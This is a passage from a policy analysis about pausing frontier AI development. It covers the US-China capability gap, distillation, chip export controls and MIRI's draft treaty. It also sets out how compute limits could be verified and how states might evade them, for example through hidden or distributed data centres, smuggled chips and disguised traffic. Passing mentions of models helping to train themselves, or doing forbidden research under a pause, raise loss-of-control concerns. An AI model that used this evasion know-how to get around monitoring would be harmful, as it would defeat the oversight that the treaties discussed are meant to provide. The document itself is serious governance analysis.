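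Other estimates of the present gap differ partly because they compare different things. The UK's AI Security Institute, which looked only at open models, found that the best Chinese ones were four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla estimated the gap for open models in September at three to six months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* adds that new obstacles for Chinese developers could widen this to nine months. Trump told reporters the same month that America led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but he gave no basis for the figure.

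Chinese state media prefer to express the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Qi cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. On the benchmark index that Tom's Hardware cites, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, recently scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. The two figures differ partly because they come from different tests and partly because they come from different dates. The gap narrows when a Chinese company releases a strong model and widens with the next American release.

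### If America slowed down alone

ChinaTalk examined two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts the inputs to AI research, for instance by capping companies' compute or limiting their use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects America would lose a sizable part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so losing a large share of its compute would set a company back less than one might expect.

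The 16-fold compute advantage in the Institute for Progress's figures is four doublings. If every doubling adds the same amount to the lead, each adds roughly 3.3 months. The table shows what the lead would eventually be if American labs used only part of their compute and Chinese labs used all of theirs.

| Share of compute American labs use | Advantage over Chinese labs | Lead without fast-following | Lead if fast-following recovers half |
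|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A sixteenth | 1 to 1 | None | None |

The result depends on the starting advantage, which others put lower. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates it at nine to one for the two countries as a whole. At that ratio, the US lead without fast-following would be about ten months at full compute and about seven months at half compute.

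Parrack still thinks America can slow down without falling behind China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast once the two had equally capable models. It could therefore use some of its lead to work on safety and security, then match China's pace with a fraction of its own compute. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when America could not. The objection has some merit, since four Chinese labs of that size would together have more compute than the American lab.

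In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building but hold new models back longer for safety tests. If fast-following is worth six months to China and American labs hold their models for an extra six, Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance may hardly change. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold and possibly widen. But capabilities inside American companies would grow as fast as before, so the delay would do little about the danger of AI improving itself there.

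Neither scenario has American companies stopping altogether. If they did, Chinese developers could keep learning from the models already released until they had matched them. After that, the lack of newer American models would slow them down, but their own research would continue. The Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier, who can gain on the speedboat but never overtake it. That comparison fails if American development stops, because Chinese developers can also make progress on their own. ChinaTalk's estimates therefore support a limited American slowdown much better than a long pause by America alone.

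Qian doubts that any lead over China would be large enough to satisfy Washington. People there told Qian that America needed stricter export controls to feel comfortable slowing down, but nobody could say how large a lead would be enough. Unless that is specified, the argument that America must get ahead first can be used to postpone a slowdown indefinitely. Qian also thinks people in Washington overrate China's advantages in talent, electricity and data. For example, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

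### How much Chinese progress is homegrown

ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on how much China gains from American work. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggling or espionage. Only the American contribution would shrink if the United States slowed down.

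Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese labs could easily replace what they gain from distilling American models. Chinese experts could write the training examples themselves, and labs distil mainly because it is cheaper. Distilled data also mostly gives a model its starting point, while the big gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

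If Beren is right, cutting off distillation would cost Chinese labs money more than time. But reinforcement learning takes up more than half of American companies' compute, the Hindustan Times reports, and compute is what Chinese labs lack most. They could make up for the shortage with better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, only better algorithms could take them past the frontier, because copying a rival's ideas or training on its models can do little more than close the gap. According to ChinaTalk, labs with less compute are unlikely to out-invent labs that can run far more experiments, and Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies.

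American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says its countermeasures have cut this collection by 90–99%, but expects people to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning protects coding less than some other skills, because customers can still see the commands the model issues and the code it produces, and Chinese labs can train on both. ChinaTalk reports that China is closest to America in this kind of coding, so the average gap may overstate America's lead in the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

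China's access to chips could lengthen or shorten America's lead. Since 19 November, Washington has required some overseas data centres to get permission before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Such rentals provide nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In the rough calculation above, losing all the rented compute would add a little over a month to America's lead, and losing both sources would add nearly three. Individual companies could suffer more. VOA reports that if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

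But export controls have leaked badly before. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Middlemen may now rent computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the controls also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, a shift that may be hard to reverse. Those chips are still scarce. They need memory from makers such as China's CXMT, and only a fifth of CXMT's output of one important type is usable. America's advantage in compute therefore looks secure for a slowdown of a year or so, but much less certain for one of ten years.

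### What Beijing has said and signed

Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for joint promotion of AI "for good and for all" and said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told the Global Times that talk of runaway AI was an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed even the American proposal for talks on AI to a fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

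None of these people said that China would refuse a mutual slowdown. They were responding to an essay that also recommended tighter US chip controls on China, so their hostility is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown offer without tighter controls.

Xi visited Washington in the last week of September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because Trump prefers that term for all AI. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Afterwards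 he said America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue there would cover the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He later announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this promise. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump telling Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

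These agreements give the governments ways to talk in an emergency, but they don't limit what either country may build or show whether China would accept such a limit. Trump has ruled out slowing down, so China has not had to respond to a serious offer.

Alexander's supporter thinks China would have the stronger reason to accept a pause, because it is losing the race. This is plausible if a pause lets China catch up to a fixed limit, or if Beijing expects losing to be disastrous. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, the side that is behind may still prefer to race.

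### Whether Beijing is racing towards superintelligence

China's published plans are mostly about using AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative aim to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government. He said the army and security agencies have long wanted AI too. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), specialists say talk of a single race oversimplifies what the two countries want. America leads in large models that can act on their own, and China in physical AI such as robots.

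Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He infers from China's fast-following strategy that its leaders do not believe in superintelligence, since a government that expected the first superintelligence to be decisive would be unlikely to plan on coming second. But a country short of chips might follow the same strategy because it had no better option, which weakens the inference.

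The commentator Richard Hanania asks why China, which is so quick to suppress potential harms, even in video games, is not already slowing AI research. Its leaders may not think advanced AI is very dangerous, or they may be more afraid of falling behind. If they don't believe in superintelligence, they have little reason to race for it, but also little reason to make concessions for a treaty against it.

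Chinese officials' beliefs could change quickly, and American speeches about winning the AI race could persuade them that there is one. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* suggested that officials in Beijing knew of the American idea that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications. It warned that if they came to believe American companies were close, they might move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips.

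Chinese companies may also have different aims from the government. The Chinese company MiniMax says one of its models helped to train itself, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A government with no plan for superintelligence could still allow its companies to work towards it.

### The cost of misjudging Beijing

Hawks can accept most of this and still oppose slowing down. One of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 describes a world where China has caught up with or overtaken America, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models make automated repression possible on a huge scale. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and benefits from controls on them, but the danger can still be real. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found that researchers linked to China's army and defence industry wrote much of the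 country's research on how to distil leading models without being detected.

Hawks can add that wrongly assuming China is racing is the less serious mistake, because the United States gives up some safety but can still negotiate later. If it wrongly assumes China is not racing, it may find out only when China is ahead, and by then it may have no remedy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose slowing down alone brings a benefit of 1 if the United States keeps its lead and a harm of 3 if China overtakes it. Slowing down then makes sense only if the chance of being overtaken is below 25%. If the harm is 9, the limit falls to 10%.

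This is a good argument against a long unilateral pause. It is weaker against a short slowdown, because it depends on how likely China is to overtake America, not just on how likely it is to try. By ChinaTalk's estimates, China could race at full speed and still remain behind. The argument also assumes that Washington can negotiate later, which fails if racing leads to a loss of control first. People who think that is likely will favor slowing down over racing. The argument supports demanding strict inspection as part of a conditional agreement, but not refusing to offer one.

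Some specialists also doubt that a Chinese lead would be decisive. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable. Users already switch between them freely, and four of the six most-used models on one large marketplace in April 2026 were Chinese. This is fair evidence about today's market, but weaker evidence about the case hawks have in mind, a system that could disable another country's defences.

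### What would settle the disagreement

The next year should test how much China depends on America. Now that American companies are blocking distillation, growth in the gap towards 13–14 months would support ChinaTalk's view, while a gap that stays near six months would support Beren's. But the chip rule took effect at almost the same time, so a wider gap would not show which measure had caused it. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States will find it harder to protect its lead during a slowdown.

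Beijing's intentions will become clearer when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The head of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) predicted in June that this would happen before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether Xi will then require licences, lock the model down or let the company release it. Licences with real safety tests would suggest that Beijing takes the danger seriously. If the government instead pooled several companies' chips for one secret project, the hawks would have much better evidence than they have now.

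A government might restrict a model either because it feared the model or to keep an advantage, so secrecy alone would prove little about China's motives. China's commerce ministry has reportedly discussed export controls on models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and Trivium China, a research firm, says Beijing is trying to balance competitiveness, security and control.

Washington could test Beijing's willingness to sign a treaty more directly by proposing a specific limit that would apply only if both countries accepted it, with inspections of data centres in both. If Beijing rejected inspections on any terms, that would support the hawks' position. If it asked for looser chip controls in return, the two governments would at least have something to bargain over.

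## Whether a pause could be verified and enforced

People who say a pause can't be enforced might mean that inspectors would never find a hidden data centre, or that they couldn't tell what the chips in a known one were doing. They might also mean that better algorithms would soon make large data centres unnecessary, or that nobody would dare to punish violators. Each claim needs different evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

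### Why most proposals limit compute

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build a frontier model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but compute requires chips, which are physical objects that very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and three companies supply the fast memory the chips need. Training a frontier model has also taken 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate). Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, and the equipment that cools them is visible in satellite images.

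Compute limits serve as a proxy for capability limits because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The number chosen matters a great deal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a maximum for a single training run. Two set it at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵, and MIRI's at 10²⁴. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit of 10²⁷ would have banned none of those, although both proposals that use it would also require licences above 10²⁵.

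OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead suggested limiting pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on compute avoids this problem if it counts reinforcement learning too, as MIRI's does.

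### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out MIRI's proposed treaty in full. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. The draft has these rules for training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
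| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Less than 10²² operations | No oversight |

People could go on using existing models. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily break the main limit. Governments would have 120 days to register and move these clusters, though an appendix more realistically allows two years to find the smallest ones. Governments would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and halt production wherever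 they couldn't track them.

The research ban would cover more efficient training methods, ways of training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number. But millions more people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

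A country under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. If the Council ordered an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and it could be required to do this up to 20 times a year. But the Council acts by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking an inspection would look very suspicious, but the other side would still have to decide how to respond.

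Responses to a violation begin with extra monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, which the other members would promise not to treat as aggression. That promise might hold if the target were a small country outside the agreement, but it would be much less likely to hold if American missiles hit a data centre in China. Between the two leading powers, the more believable penalty is that if one cheated, the other would resume development. This threat deters a government only if it prefers the pause to a race.

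### What inspectors could check now

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They propose installing simple monitoring devices in data centres and building a shared facility, checked by both sides, that could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. They reached this conclusion while assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly, both of which would make verification harder.

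In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent verification methods. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Method | State of readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Basic versions are common; robust ones need research and perhaps new chips | Activity hidden by a flaw that a supplier planted |
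| Devices that read traffic between chips | Engineers still have to design and test suitable ones | Undeclared work that nobody can yet tell from the declared task |
| Power sensors, plus rerunning some declared work | Technical problems remain | Code or data written to fool the rerun |
| Whistleblowers | Ready | A small and loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Mostly ready | People who lie well |
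| Intelligence agencies | Already at work | Unknown, and other countries can't easily check their findings |

Several imperfect methods together are much harder to evade than one, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, the last three methods would all work less well against a project with few staff.

Scher and colleagues expect two to five years of work before monitoring built into chips could resist a capable government. Inspectors with physical access can do some of the same job sooner. They need no new technology to confirm that a data centre is switched off, and the draft would require a shutdown wherever monitoring fell short. People would then lose the AI services those chips provide. A pause could therefore start before the monitoring tools are ready, but starting early would mean losing more of these services.

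The draft's assumption about existing models may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues exempted the use of these models because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. By 2026, METR's review of Anthropic suggested that models could. Krueger's worry that permitted models would do forbidden research would therefore apply to a pause that began now. Checking what a model is working on is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

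### How better algorithms weaken a limit

The hardest problem for any limit on compute is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a training run that needs C operations today will need

C / rᵗ

after t years. At a sixfold improvement, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁶ / 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, after two years. It would slip below the draft's limit seven months later. The next table shows how much depends on the rate.

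| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time until the run falls below 10²⁴ | Time until 16 H100s can do it in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

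Researchers disagree widely about the rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that put it at roughly two to six times per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16 to 60 times, using models from 2023–2025. One reader objected that most of that result came from a few models whose developers had wasted a lot of compute. A cruder calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a range of two to 400 times, with a median of about ten.

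The highest figures measure how quickly developers match a capability someone else has already reached. Some of that progress may come from copying the leader, and nobody can copy a dangerous model that doesn't exist yet. The lower figures are therefore probably a better guide to how soon someone could secretly build the first one. A pause might slow progress further even if research remained legal, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on investment in compute, which a pause would restrict.

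If a research ban cut the yearly improvement from six times to one and a half, the 10²⁶ run would stay above the draft's limit for about 11 years instead of 2.6. But progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery of that size would equal about 13 months of progress at the sixfold rate, and perhaps only a few people would know about it.

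Nobody has yet shown that a research ban would work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify compliance, from search warrants to reviews of training code, but Scher says some are not ready to use. Peter Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. That safeguard would largely disappear if AI could do the research instead.

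### Hidden data centres

Better algorithms also make cheating easier to hide, because a smaller cluster can do the same training. The times in this table use the draft's assumptions about chip speed and ignore the difficulty of fitting a large model onto few chips.

| H100s in the cluster | How easy it is to find | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations | Time for the same result after two years of sixfold gains |
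|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 12 days | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually spot it | 4 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Its cooling looks like a hotel's or a hospital's | 3 years | 1 month |
| 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container | 32 years | 11 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most facilities with 10,000 H100s, but far fewer below that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could deliberately hide even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines one proposed hiding place, though it is unclear whether anyone could put enough chips under water to train a frontier model.

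Tracking chips may work better than looking for the buildings that house them. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million. A secret cluster could therefore be very large, with up to roughly a million chips, though the untraced chips are not evidence that one exists. Smuggled chips are among the hardest to trace. Tracking future production would keep the number of untraced chips from growing but would not find those already missing.

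A cheater could also spread training across many small clusters. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year and working over the internet did not slow the clusters down, then after two years 23 clusters of 16 H100s each could complete in three months a run that originally required 10²⁶ operations. The clusters would cost less than $12 million at 2025 prices. The draft would forbid this, because it counts chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the chips were working together. Peter Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

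### Stolen and copied models

If someone trains a dangerous model before a pause begins, controlling chips may not be enough. A model that takes thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are easy to copy, and those of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Someone could steal a copy, or the developer could keep one after promising to delete it. Peter Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

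Inspectors would then have to watch computers that merely run AI, including very small clusters. If the weights became public, it might be practically impossible to stop people from using them. This is a strong reason to pause before such a model exists, and to protect the weights of frontier models in the meantime. A later pause could still help by stopping the next and more dangerous model.

### Secrecy and liberty

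Governments may reject even effective inspections because inspectors could learn military secrets or see a company's training code, which is among its most valuable assets. The draft would let inspectors rely more on automated checks at sensitive sites, but a rival might see every exception as an opportunity to cheat. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme around this conflict between verification and secrecy, which is partly why it would take years to build.

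The burden on individuals depends on how small a cluster inspectors have to control. Almost nobody owns 16 H100s, so the draft's chip rules would not reach people's homes at first. Its research rules would be more intrusive, because they would restrict publication and subject researchers to interviews about their work. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a few people in control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom more. That argument is persuasive only if someone is likely to build a superintelligence unless there is a pause. Baker and colleagues recommend leaving small projects alone and requiring several parties to approve any use of a remote switch that disables chips.

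The faster the limit had to fall, the sooner Max Hodak's "exhaustive surveillance state" would become a realistic fear. If 16 chips were only just safe today, a sixfold yearly improvement would force the limit down to about three chips after one year and below one after two. The draft starts with a large margin, which would delay this but not prevent it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try.

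### Two years or several decades

Governments could verify a two-year pause mostly by monitoring large data centres they already know about. If training became six times more efficient each year, the 10²⁶ run would still need more computation than the draft allows when the pause ended. The main weakness is that the best verification tools would not be ready in time. The two governments would also have to accept inspectors, idle chips and some risk of a hidden cluster.

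Over longer periods, both the number of chips and how efficiently developers use them matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding compute. In one example, a country six months behind would need a year to catch up in secret, but only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In another example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile for both countries for about 32 months, while doubling the cost means it isn't worthwhile even at the start. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a long pause should also limit chip production, as the draft allows.

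A pause of several decades would allow time to install good monitoring, but it would probably depend on the research ban. If training efficiency improved even threefold a year, then after ten years one H100 could do the equivalent of the 10²⁶ run in about 20 days. With sixfold yearly improvement, it would take half an hour. Progress might slow long before then, but people designing a treaty can't count on that.

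More money, more access or a greater willingness to switch chips off would reduce the difficulties posed by missing tools, untraced chips and the secrecy of military sites. A government's refusal to admit inspectors would defeat a treaty, but that would be a political choice it could reverse.

Better algorithms, growing stocks of chips and the spread of chip-making limit how long compute controls can work. These are good objections to a promise that the controls will hold for 30 years, but much weaker objections to a two-year pause. If algorithmic efficiency really improves 60-fold a year, however, even two years is too long without a lower compute limit or a successful research ban.

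Showing that enforcement is impossible would require evidence that people can already train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers, or that copies of one are already beyond anyone's control. None of the studies here provides that evidence. But Peter Barnett warns that there may be no clear sign before either happens. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, whether or not they have decided to pause.

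## What past restraints on technology show

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, accept that governments can delay or regulate a technology, but they think nobody can forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Some of their examples support this claim well. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated the creator of a popular encryption program. The policy collapsed within five years because the software spread over the internet.

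Other restraints have lasted longer.

| Restraint | Why someone might break it | Who checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls, 1990s | Profit and privacy | Export officials | Collapsed within five years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Fear of armed neighbours | International inspectors | Still in force; one member left and tested a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Fear that rivals were cheating | Nobody | Still in force; the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
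| Moratorium on some genetic experiments, 1974–75 | Credit for a discovery | Other scientists | Held for seven months, then gave way to safety rules |
| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Fame and a few customers | National authorities | No confirmed birth in nearly 30 years |

### How far nuclear weapons spread

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing can replace them. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that 15, 20 or 25 might have it in the 1970s. Nine have it now. But his figure was more a warning than a forecast, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one. The number of countries that have the bomb, are seeking it or are considering it has fallen only from 13 around 1960 to 11 today, according to an opinion piece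 carried by ArcaMax.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* describes a bargain in which these five would work towards disarmament and help other members acquire peaceful nuclear technology, while the others would never seek weapons. Argentine critics called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", and the criticism has some merit. The world's nuclear states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

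Four countries have nuclear weapons today besides the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had its first weapons before it took effect. North Korea joined but withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check members' nuclear sites, with mixed success. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their worst failure. In 1991 coalition forces found that Iraq had a complete bomb design and enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and was perhaps less than a year from its first test. The agency then began looking for hidden sites as well as checking declared ones,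 and 133 countries have accepted stricter inspections. The agency still largely missed a Syrian site that Israel bombed in 2007.

The nuclear nonproliferation treaty is now under strain. In May 2026 its members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of it, and Iran was keeping inspectors out of sites that the United States had bombed, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). In November Iranian legislators debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

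A pause on frontier AI would require more of the leading powers than this treaty does, because the treaty lets them keep and improve their weapons. The halt in nuclear testing is a closer precedent. The Soviet Union last tested a bomb in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, though the treaty that would ban all tests has never come into force. Seismic stations can detect any sizeable explosion, but the United States has accused Russia of very small secret tests. Experts warned in May that all three countries might resume testing. These countries stopped testing only after they had working arsenals, whereas an AI pause would require them to stop before they had built the system they wanted.

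### The treaty or American power?

In 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby called for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* answered that American power had done far more than treaties to stop the spread of the bomb. Most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they believed the United States would defend them. Israel built its arsenal when it was unsure of American support, and the same doubt is now leading South Korea and Japan to reconsider. The treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan.

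American power mattered, as when the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan into stopping their nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s. But neutral Sweden also gave up its programme, and Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry by opening their plants to each other's inspectors.

CSIS replies that the treaty helps powerful countries decide when to act. It has no enforcement powers, but inspectors' reports give governments grounds for sanctions or threats. Inspectors also confirmed that Libya had kept its promise to disarm. *Strategies of Inhibition*, by the historian Gavin (2015), describes treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action as parts of one American strategy, applied to friends and enemies alike. The treaty was therefore partly an instrument of American power, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

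CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies that tried to isolate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six found that members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared similar countries inside and outside the treaty. It estimated that non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons each year, compared with 1.14% for members. If those rates held for ten years, about half of the non-members would start a programme, compared with 11% of the members.

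The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can say by how much, because countries choose whether to join. A government with no interest in the bomb will sign readily, and one that secretly wants it has good reason to look uninterested. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this, but they could not observe what governments wanted.

The Free Beacon's argument damages the AI proposal more than the treaty's reputation. The United States could persuade South Korea to forgo nuclear weapons by promising to defend it, but it can't offer China similar protection from American AI. If the American and Chinese governments did agree, however, they might be able to persuade other countries to join. China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised both the United States and the Soviet Union, and CSIS credits it with pushing the two rivals to create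 the treaty together.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it includes no routine inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to learn the programme's scale only in 1989, when a senior scientist,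 Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons. If he remembered correctly, the Soviet Union was partly competing with an American program that had already ended. Inspections might have reassured the Soviets about that program as well as restraining their own.

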